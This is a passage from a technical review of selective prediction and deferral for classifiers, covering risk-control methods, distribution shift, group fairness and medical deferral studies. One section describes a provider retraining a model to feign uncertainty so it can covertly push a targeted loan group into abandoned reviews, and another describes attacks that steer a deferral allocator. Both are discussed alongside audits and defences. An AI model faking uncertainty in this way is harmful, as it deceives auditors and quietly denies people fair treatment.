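Some methods omit the correction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing the largest grid value whose exact bound meets the target, with each bound computed at the full δ. Without a restriction on the order of the tests, the overall chance of a false pass can exceed δ.

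Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm sorts m labelled cases by confidence and places the cut-off in the middle. It computes the exact limit for the cases above the cut-off, using δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. If the limit is below the target, the next cut-off accepts more cases; otherwise, it accepts fewer. The search halves the remaining range k times, so 5,000 cases need 13 tests.

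They tried this on an image network with a 6.5% error rate on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images and δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the system classified 78.6% of the separate test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it classified 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) still uses the algorithm when identifying molecules from mass spectra.

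The proof has a gap because it treats each cut-off as fixed in advance, although the labels determine where the search goes next. The correction is still sufficient if the true selective risk never falls as coverage grows. In that case, a safe cut-off that fails its test by chance only sends the search towards stricter cut-offs, which are also safe. A false pass can then happen only at one of the k cut-offs that the search would visit if every test gave the right result. The published algorithm returns the last cut-off it tried, even if it failed, so it is safer to keep the last one that passed.

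### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a more general procedure, which assumes only that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution:

1. List the cut-offs before looking at the fresh labels, from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. For each cut-off, count the n accepted cases and the k errors among them.
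3. Compute the p-value, which is the probability of k or fewer errors in n cases if the error rate were exactly the target.
4. Go down the list for as long as the p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first cut-off that fails.
5. Use the last cut-off that passed, or withhold everything if none did.

The procedure needs no correction for the number of cut-offs, because to certify any unsafe cut-off it must first certify the earliest unsafe one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

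Suppose the insurer wants at most 3% errors with 95% confidence. It labels 1,000 new letters, which happen to match the expected proportions, and lists three cut-offs on its logistic score.

| Cut-off | Letters answered | Accepted | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | printed | 600 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0 | printed, typed | 850 | 16 | 0.03 |
| −2 | all but policy-number letters | 950 | 46 | above 0.99 |

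The procedure accepts the cut-off at 0, which gives 85% coverage. With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be below 0.0167, and the insurer could answer only the printed forms.

The insurer needs many more letters to prove that the error rate is below a limit when that limit is close to the true rate. The true rate for printed and typed letters is 1.88%, which is below a 2% limit, but the insurer would need about 38,000 accepted letters to show this, even if the sample matched the true rate exactly.

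Testing in order can also stop too early. A very strict cut-off may accept only 50 letters, which is too few to show that the error rate is below 1% even if all 50 answers are correct. The procedure would then stop and withhold every answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, each with an equal share of δ. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to decide when a language model should abstain.

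### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods usually limit an average error rate instead of certifying a particular cut-off. They assume only that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

The standard method works when the loss can only fall as the cut-off gets stricter. This holds for wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including the withheld ones. With n labelled cases and a limit α, the system uses the most permissive cut-off at which

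(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 999 letters and α = 0.01, this allows nine wrong answers. The next letter then has at most a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, averaged over the possible samples of labelled letters. But a system that answers only 10% of its letters could meet this limit with a selective risk of 10%.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) covers both types of limit and allows errors of different severity. For a new case with unknown loss L between 0 and 1, the method uses labelled data to compute a number E ≥ 0 such that the average of L · E is at most 1. The system answers when E is at least 1/α. Then αE is at least 1, so the loss is at most α · L · E, which averages at most α. To limit the average loss per answer, the method decides on a whole batch of cases together. One application is shortlisting drug candidates,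 where some false leads waste more money than others.

A stricter cut-off can raise selective risk by removing correct answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that the standard method's finite-sample theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, and offers a guarantee for large samples instead.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) studies the rule of choosing the most permissive cut-off at which the observed selective risk meets the target. How far the risk can exceed the target depends on how much the cut-off moves when one labelled case is removed. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and just above with it. Learn then Test was more cautious and its results varied more, but it is designed to keep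 the risk at each chosen cut-off within the limit with 90% probability, not just on average.

Angelopoulos estimates the correction by repeatedly resampling the labelled data, but has no general proof that the estimate is large enough. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, add that the excess in selective risk is the excess in expected loss divided by coverage. At 50% coverage, an excess of 0.006 in expected loss becomes 0.012 in selective risk. Angelopoulos states the guarantee without this division.

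Wang and colleagues also found an exact counterexample to the claim that a slightly stricter rule always meets its target. The rule uses the most permissive cut-off at which (errors + 1)/answers is at most α. With 25 labelled cases and α = 20%, the selective risk is 20.8%, slightly above the target.

The paper's own method certifies a strict cut-off on separate data and then allows a limited number of further answers. The table gives results on TriviaQA with a 20% limit, pooled over 100 random splits of the data.

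| Model | (errors + 1) rule: coverage | Selective risk | Certified method: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 9.1% |

The uncorrected rule stays very close to the limit, while the certified method loses 16 to 34 percentage points of coverage. Most of that loss is avoidable in principle, since the certified selective risk is only about half the limit. Learn then Test answered more questions than the certified method in 51 of 60 comparisons across three question sets, and its guarantee applies to the chosen cut-off. It is the better default for an insurer that must prove it meets its error limit, as long as the new letters resemble the labelled ones.

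## Changed data, small groups and deliberate attack

An abstention score is fitted to the classifier's past errors, so it can become inaccurate when the pattern of errors changes. Suppose the insurer's classifier misclassifies 2% of letters about storm damage. With c = 0.05, the logistic score for these letters is ln(0.05/0.02), or +0.92, so the system answers. The insurer then moves some storm claims to a different desk, and the error rate on these letters rises to 20%. The best score would now be ln(0.05/0.20), or −1.39. But the letters look the same as before, so the score stays at +0.92 and the system keeps answering, with an expected loss of 0.20 per letter instead of the 0.05 for abstaining.

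The failure goes unnoticed because the system's coverage, scores and confidence all stay the same, and the clerk sees only the letters on which the system abstains.

An error limit can fail even when no conditional error has changed. The insurer's earlier test showed, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 3% when the system answers printed forms and typed letters. If printed forms fall from 60% to 20% of the post and typed letters rise from 25% to 65%, the selective risk goes from 1.9% to 3.3%. But the decisions are still best for c = 0.05, because they depend only on each letter's conditional error.

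### What a learned score can detect

Learned scores are good at finding ambiguous inputs. For example, the labelled data includes handwritten letters and the classifier's errors on them, so training can give such letters low scores.

An unfamiliar input, such as a letter in a language the insurer has never received, has no counterpart in the labelled data, so its score is an extrapolation and may be high or low. A separate measure of the input's distance from the training data can flag it without correctness labels.

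Neither method can detect a change in the relationship between input and label, such as the one in the storm letters. The old and new letters are identical in everything the system measures, so any function of the input gives the same output for both. The change can be detected only with new labels that record whether the classifier was correct.

### A test on changed data

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on language models that choose from a numbered list of options. They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four tasks, including sorting news stories and answering science questions. They fitted an abstention score by logistic regression on four numbers: the highest probability, the gap between the top two options, the entropy of the probabilities and the number of options. For the regression, they used correctness labels from the original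 tasks and from two others that stood in for future changes. They set the cut-off using Learn then Test, with an error limit of 10% at 90% confidence.

The nine changed test sets included bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents, news with skewed class frequencies, requests that fitted none of the options, and reworded options. With three training runs, this gave 27 tests per model.

| Model | Abstention score | Coverage | Average selective risk | Tests above 10% |
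|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | learned | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | learned | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

Even on unchanged data, 90% confidence would allow an average of up to 2.7 failures in 27, so the learned score did well. Its AURC was almost the same as that of the highest probability for the small model (0.228 and 0.229) and slightly worse for the larger one (0.096 and 0.090), so its advantage didn't come from ranking the answers better. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cut-off on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with few options and tasks with many. The learned score could adjust for this because the number of options was one of its inputs.

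Both scores failed under some changes to the data. On the bank questions and a set of financial news, the small model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of answers it was most confident about, so no cut-off could have picked out many reliable answers. When the team removed the right option from the list, making every answer wrong, the learned score withheld only 36% of the small model's answers and 17% of the larger one's.

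Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline with images. The more severely they distorted the images, the further accuracy at a given coverage fell below what an ideal ranking would achieve.

### Adding a test for unfamiliar inputs

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule when some inputs come from outside the classifier's domain. They set one cost, c_in, for withholding an answer on a familiar input and another, c_out, for answering an unfamiliar one. A wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. For a fixed classifier, their argument leads to withholding the answer when

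(1 − c_in − c_out) · e(x) + c_out · ρ(x) > c_in

Here e(x) is the conditional error on familiar inputs, and ρ(x) is the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. The left side is the expected loss from answering, relative to the density of familiar inputs, and the right side is the loss from withholding an answer.

Suppose c_in = 0.04 and c_out = 0.16, so that an error has a weight of 0.80, 20 times that of referring a familiar letter. A letter with e(x) = 0.02 is worth answering if ρ(x) is below 0.15. At e(x) = 0.04, ρ(x) must be below 0.05. Because the two risks add up, the system may have to withhold an answer even when each risk would pass a separate test.

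A confidence threshold can miss unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the insurer's classifier was trained only on complaints and claims, and customers begin to send cancellations. One letter has a 90% chance of being a complaint and a 10% chance of being a claim. Another has a 9% chance of being a complaint, a 1% chance of being a claim and a 90% chance of being a cancellation. The classifier divides all of the probability between complaints and claims, so it can be 90% confident that each letter is a complaint. It would be right about 90% of letters like the first and 9% of letters like the second.

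In practice, no one knows ρ(x), so Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with an existing measure of familiarity, computed from ordinary training data. They combine this with the softmax confidence, without changing the classifier. They tested the method on a network already trained on ImageNet, and half the images in each test were unfamiliar. The table gives a weighted error rate, averaged over all coverages. Answering an unfamiliar image counts three times as much as misclassifying a familiar one.

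| Unfamiliar images | Softmax alone | With residual measure | With feature-size measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.257 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| Texture | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O (other objects) | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The residual measure is based on how much of an image's features falls outside the main directions of variation in the training data. It helped on five of the eight collections tested and made results worse on the other three. The measure based on the overall size of the features did worse than softmax alone on all eight, although it had beaten softmax in every comparison on a CIFAR-100 classifier. A familiarity measure that works for one classifier can therefore make another worse, so the insurer would need to test any such measure on examples of the unfamiliar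 letters it expects.

A distance measure also made results worse in the language-model study. When Saeed and colleagues included the distance from familiar inputs in their learned score, the number of tests above the limit, summed over three limits, rose from 16 to 20 for the small model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.54 and 0.50. After training on the two stand-in tasks, the score treated unfamiliar inputs as likely errors. This was correct for the bank questions, but some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the model got some familiar-looking exam questions wrong with high confidence.

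The image tests were more favourable to distance measures because every unfamiliar image counted as one the system should decline. Unfamiliarity is strong evidence of an error when the right answer isn't among the classes, but much weaker evidence when the classifier might still label the input correctly.

### Rejecting for lack of knowledge

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only when the model has too little data, and not when the outcome is noisy. They split the expected loss T of a prediction into two parts:

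T = A + E

A is the expected loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, and E is the extra loss from not knowing them. Under the rule, the classifier answers when E is below a set limit, however large A is.

For example, suppose a model was trained on 1,000 letters of one kind, 500 claims and 500 complaints. It was trained on no letters of a second kind, and for these it assigns equal weight to every probability of a claim from 0 to 1. Its prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong for either kind, so T = 0.5. If the true probability of a claim is θ, the ideal predictor is wrong with probability min(θ, 1 − θ). For the second kind this averages 0.25, so E = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. For the first kind, θ is almost certainly close to 0.5, so E is only about 0.013. With a limit of 0.05 on E, the model would answer the first kind and decline the second.

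Under the abstention loss with c = 0.05, the system should withhold both. The rule of Franc and Paplham is optimal for a different loss, which counts only errors that more data could have prevented. That loss makes sense if the clerk would also have to guess the noisy letters, because a referral would then cost money and gain nothing, but it makes less sense if the clerk can phone the customer.

The method also needs a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its parameters, while a frozen classifier usually has one set of parameter values. It wouldn't help with the storm letters either, because E shrinks as data accumulate, even if the data are out of date.

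### Unequal effects on groups

Abstaining can make a classifier more accurate on average but less accurate for a minority. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* when they applied confidence thresholds to classifiers that predicted hair colour from CelebA photographs. The classifiers had learned to rely on gender, and in the group where this caused the most errors, their more confident answers were more likely to be wrong.

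The mechanism depends on what they call the margin, which is the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers whose margins are close to zero. Suppose 10% of the insurer's letters come from people writing in a second language. Their margins follow a bell curve with mean −0.2, and everyone else's follow one with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of 0.88 in the measure used by Jones and colleagues, has these effects:

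| | Second-language writers | Everyone else | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 42.1% | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy with the threshold | 35.2% | 99.1% | 95.9% |
| Coverage with the threshold | 32.7% | 69.8% | 66.1% |

The classifier gives a confident wrong answer for 21% of second-language letters and a confident right answer for only 12%, so removing the doubtful answers leaves mostly errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if it starts below.

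The gap can also widen when every group improves. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Their remedy is to train the classifier to minimise the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. This brought the groups' accuracies much closer together before abstention, and abstaining improved the worst group at nearly the same rate as the others. But this training requires group labels, and it changes the classifier.

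A learned score can address part of the problem while the classifier stays frozen. The best rule keeps the selective risk below c in every group, not only overall. But if nearly all second-language letters have a conditional error above c, nearly all of them go to the clerk, and their writers get slower answers instead of wrong ones. The insurer should therefore compare both coverage and selective risk between groups.

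The labelled data may also contain too few letters from a small group to fit the score to that group. If a group makes up 1% of the post, 1,000 labelled letters include only about 10 from it. Proving a 1% error limit for that group alone would require labelling about 30,000 randomly chosen accepted letters to get the minimum of 299 from it.

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) grouped people in the Adult dataset, which records income and personal details, so that everyone in a group had identical recorded details. They found that 37% of the non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. Since small samples lead to low confidence, a confidence threshold abstains most often on minorities.

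Their own classifier uses data from broader groups when a group is small, and abstains only when the evidence rules out both possible answers. For example, if exactly 50 of the 100 people in a group have a high income, neither answer is defensible for the whole group. On three datasets, the classifier was more accurate than the standard ones on the groups it gave an answer for. But it can't be added to an existing classifier, because it builds its predictions directly from the data.

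Abstaining can lower a classifier's error rate without making outcomes more equal between groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that abstaining always reduced the overall error rate. But it changed the difference between groups' rates of favourable decisions unpredictably, much as abstaining at random did.

### Attacks on the classifier and the score

An attacker who can alter the inputs to a two-stage system can make the classifier answer wrongly while keeping the abstention score above zero. The attacker can also push the score below zero on inputs that the classifier would get right.

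A forced error costs the insurer far more than a needless referral, but referrals can overwhelm a clerk who can read only 1,500 letters a day. If an attacker makes the system refer an extra 1,000 of 10,000 letters, the genuinely difficult cases will wait longer.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks on the second stage of a deferral system, in which a trained allocator sends each input to a fixed model or to one of several experts. The attacks changed only the images the allocator received; the model and experts still worked from the originals. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts.

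| Allocator | Original images | General attack | Attack steering images to the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| Defended | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The standard system lost more than 55 percentage points even though no model or expert had become worse. A system with one reliable clerk is less vulnerable because an attacker can't steer inputs to a weak expert.

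The defence adds a penalty to the training loss for how far the allocator's scores can move when the input changes slightly. On CIFAR-100, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8 points and raises accuracy under the general attack by 32.6 points, so it improves overall accuracy if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. In an object-detection task, it lowered the score on unaltered images only from 44.4 to 43.9, and raised the score under attack from 9.7 to 39.0.

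Montreuil and colleagues prove a consistency bound for the deferral loss under the worst alteration of a limited size. The bound doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, since even the best allocator may do badly under attack, and it doesn't cover larger alterations. The frozen classifier also remains as vulnerable as before.

### Providers who fake uncertainty

A provider can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model appear uncertain about these people and sends them into a long review that many will abandon.

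To show this is possible, the team retrained models to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes for a chosen group, with the correct class slightly ahead. In a credit dataset, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy for this group was 93.6% before retraining and 93.7% after, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

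A calibration check can expose the manipulation, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The auditor supplies test cases, and the provider proves that the calibration error is below an agreed limit. The provider uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method, to do this without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model but 333 seconds per image for a model that estimates age from faces. At that rate, 1,000 images would take almost four days.

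The auditor will miss the manipulation unless the audit data include enough people from the targeted group. Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further.

In a two-stage system, the provider could leave the classifier unchanged and fit an abstention score that is negative for the unwanted group. The classifier's confidence would then pass the calibration check. To detect this, an outsider would need the withheld answers, with correctness labels for a random sample of them. If the classifier is wrong on only 2% of the answers withheld from a group, a stated abstention cost of 0.05 can't justify withholding them all.

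### What monitoring and refitting can repair

Some changes can be detected without correctness labels. Saeed and colleagues compared each class's frequency in the model's last 50 answers with its usual frequency. This test caught 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequencies, which detectors based on confidence or distance missed. It wouldn't catch the change in the storm letters, because the classifier still gives the same answers.

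To catch that change, the insurer has to check some of the answers it accepts. Among 30 accepted storm letters, the chance of three or more errors is about 2% if the error rate is still 2%, and 96% if it has risen to 20%. But if only 5% of accepted letters are about storms, the insurer has to check about 600 random accepted letters to find 30. It also has to count errors on storm letters separately, because a rise in their error rate would change the overall rate much less.

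Labels can also be missing for the cases on which a classifier abstains. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who learn the outcome only for the people they accept, which makes differences between groups hard to measure. If a classifier abstains on every case from some group and nobody records the outcomes, there will be no labels that could show the abstentions were unnecessary.

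Statistical corrections can help with some missing labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a fixed model's error in a new setting when the mix of inputs has changed and past decisions determined which outcomes were observed. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than estimates from methods that corrected for only one of these problems. But the method assumes that the link between input and outcome is the same in both settings, so it can't detect a change in that link.

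Once the insurer has new correctness labels, it can limit the damage by refitting the score. The expected loss on a storm letter rose from 0.02 to 0.20, and withholding the answer lowers it to 0.05. Refitting therefore removes 0.15 of the 0.18 increase, and only a better classifier can remove the other 0.03. If the classifier's conditional error rises above c on every kind of letter, the refitted system will withhold every answer.

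If the model itself changes, an old score may no longer be useful, even with new labels for resetting the cut-off. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base language models but only 0.51, close to chance, for versions trained further as assistants. Moving the cut-off can't fix a score that has become uninformative, so anyone using a model hosted by another company should find out when it changes.

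## Abstention in medicine and other safety-critical work

An abstention is useful only if whoever handles the case next does better than the classifier would have. We have assumed so far that the insurer's clerk charges 2 euros a letter and never makes a mistake. In practice, the person or system that takes over makes mistakes, takes time and can handle only a limited number of cases. People may also decide differently when they know that the classifier has abstained.

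*Deferral* is abstention that counts the fallback's own errors and costs. Let q(x) be the probability that the fallback gets input x wrong, and β its fee as a fraction of the cost of an error. Deferring has an expected loss of β + q(x), so the system should answer when

e(x) < β + q(x)

The abstention cost c is now the fee plus the fallback's chance of error. A constant c is right only if that sum is the same for every input. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30% of handwritten letters and the clerk misroutes 10%. With a fee of β = 0.05, c is 0.15, so the clerk should get the letter. If the handwriting is so bad that the clerk misroutes 28%, c is 0.33 and the classifier should answer, even though it is wrong slightly more often than the clerk.

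Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*, prove a rule of this kind for a fixed classifier on a device that can pass inputs to a model on a server. They also multiply q(x) by a second cost, which can exceed 1 if the expert's mistakes do more harm than the classifier's.

The insurer can train the score by replacing c in the second-stage loss with β + 1[clerk wrong]. With the exponential Φ, the best score becomes ½ · ln((β + q)/e). Training requires the clerk's answer on every labelled letter, including those that are easy for the classifier.

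### Choosing among several experts

A withheld case may have more than one place to go. Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, freeze the classifier and train a second function to choose between its answer and several experts. Deferring to expert j has a cost cⱼ(x, y), such as the expert's fee plus 1 if the expert is wrong. With the logistic loss, training minimises

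−1[h(x) = y] · ln p₀ − Σⱼ (1 − cⱼ(x, y)) · ln pⱼ

where p₀ is the probability that the second function assigns to keeping the classifier's answer, and pⱼ the probability for expert j. The best probabilities are proportional to the average weights, which are 1 − e for the classifier and 1 − βⱼ − qⱼ for each expert. The system picks the largest, which is the option with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the insurer also has a specialist who charges 8 euros a letter (β = 0.20) and misroutes 1% of handwritten letters. If the clerk misroutes 10%, the weights are 0.70 for the classifier, 0.85 for the clerk and 0.79 for the specialist, so the clerk gets the letter. If the clerk misroutes 28%, the clerk's weight falls to 0.67 and the specialist gets the letter.

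With one expert and a constant cost c, the two weights are 1 − e and 1 − c, and the system answers when e is below c, which is the abstention rule. The consistency bound has the same form as the two-stage bound for abstention. It assumes that no cost exceeds 1, but an expert who charges a fee and is wrong costs 1 + β, so a user has to cap or rescale the costs for the theorem to apply.

Mao and colleagues tested the method with neural networks as the experts. With no penalty for deferring, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.6% for a small classifier alone to 72.6% when it could defer to one larger network and 77.7% when it could defer to three. With penalties of 0.30 to 0.34, three experts raised accuracy only to 72.4%, because deferring was seldom worth the penalty. The comparison omits the obvious alternative when there is no penalty, which is to send every image to the largest network.

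### CoDoC: a deferral layer for existing medical models

Hospitals often can't modify a diagnostic model because regulation or the manufacturer's rights prevent it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents a layer called CoDoC for this situation. It uses only the model's confidence score to choose between the model's answer and the clinicians'. Fitting it required the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case.

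The method compares two groups of patients at each score z. Where the model's answer is "disease", deferring helps healthy patients whom the clinician would clear and harms sick patients whom the clinician would also clear. Deferring is worthwhile when

(1 − λ) · p(z, cleared | healthy) > λ · p(z, cleared | sick)

where λ sets how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. A mirrored rule applies where the model's answer is "healthy". CoDoC smooths its estimates of these densities, because a few hundred sick patients spread over many scores give a ragged picture.

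The table shows results for breast screening. Each cell lists sensitivity, the percentage of cancers caught, and then specificity, the percentage of healthy women cleared.

| Screening data | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, two readers plus arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, same model | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
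| US, another developer's model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

The UK test set had 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. With one reader as the fallback, the system deferred about 15% of cases. With two readers and arbitration, it reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. False alarms fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a reduction of about a fifth, though the figure in the abstract is 25%. The last row is based on about 30 cancers, so detecting or missing one changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

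For tuberculosis, the team applied CoDoC to five commercial models that read chest X-rays, using records from 23,954 people in Dhaka. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the models, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and didn't help the other two. To test whether a better deferral layer could have helped, the team allowed up to ten deferral ranges and fitted them to the test data. Even with that advantage, the two strongest models hardly improved, so no deferral rule based on their confidence alone could have done much better. A score that also used the image might have.

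CoDoC is a very small fitted second stage. Dvijotham and colleagues compared it with a plain search for the best thresholds on the same confidence scores. The two methods performed almost identically when there was plenty of data for fitting, and CoDoC did better on the US dataset, which had only 26 cancers for fitting. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for adding a deferral layer to a locked model than for making that layer complicated.

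*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* uses a decision model to divide liver scans between a neural network and a radiologist. This reduced the number of scans the radiologist had to assess by 74% to 92% on the study's test sets.

CoDoC's tests used old records, in which the clinicians had read the images without knowing that a model had deferred to them. The calculation assumes that they would have made the same decisions had they known.

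### How people respond when a model abstains

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. They completed the first three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of a model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

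The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. Few real abstention scores could match that rate. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was likely to mislead.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
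| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The remaining difference in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

The type of error can matter more than the total number of errors. Suppose half of these decisions concern conditions that need treatment, and a missed treatment counts as a loss of 1 and an unneeded one as a loss of 0.2. The average loss is then 0.195 without AI, 0.260 with the misleading predictions and 0.251 with those predictions withheld. Abstention therefore removes only about a seventh of the loss that the misleading predictions added.

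Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions whose predictions they could see. Every clinician in the abstention group had first confirmed that a missing prediction could have been positive or negative. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience and profession.

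A test on wildlife photographs was more encouraging. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in images from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, all of which a model had deferred on. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the model and 61.9% when told that it had deferred, possibly because they concentrated harder. Showing them the model's guess made them less accurate, especially when the guess was wrong.

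The number of questions per case could explain why the results differ. The model has one question to answer for each photograph but three for each patient, so a clinician who sees two answers can read something into the abstention on the third. It is safest to measure q(x) with the same message and screen that people will use at work.

The wildlife test also shows that an average human error rate can be misleading. In the stored records, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of images. The people in the experiment were right on 66.3% of the deferred images that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so people like these would be right on about 0.577 × 66.3% + 0.423 × 50.5%, or 60%. Deferring therefore improves accuracy on these images by only about two percentage points, and it takes up people's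 time. The volunteers might do better than the participants, who came from an online panel and had little practice, but the deferred images are also much harder than average.

### Evidence from live care

Radiologists in Germany use a model that withholds uncertain predictions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The model tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It marked another 1.5% as highly suspicious and warned the radiologist if they had judged one of these normal. It made no prediction for the remaining 42%.

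After statistical adjustment, screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. The study took place in real patient care but was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the system. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult images. The cases on which the model abstained therefore tended to fall into the comparison group, and the team had to replace its planned analysis with one that corrected for this.

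Under the binding national guideline for German screening, two radiologists read every examination, including those the system tagged as normal, so the system never made the final decision. In the AI-supported group, the radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. The true number could be higher, because any cancers that both the radiologists and the system missed would be found only in later years.

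A randomised trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many people should read each mammogram. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the first results, from 80,033 women, showed 44.3% less reading work and 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. At least one person still read every image, and the fallback was a second radiologist.

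The fallback can also be another test. HealthDay's *AI OCT Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) describes a randomised trial in 276 patients with suspected retinal swelling from diabetes. Adding an automated eye scan as a second screening step reduced unnecessary referrals. The scan was a further test for suspected cases, so the trial gives little evidence about when a classifier should abstain.

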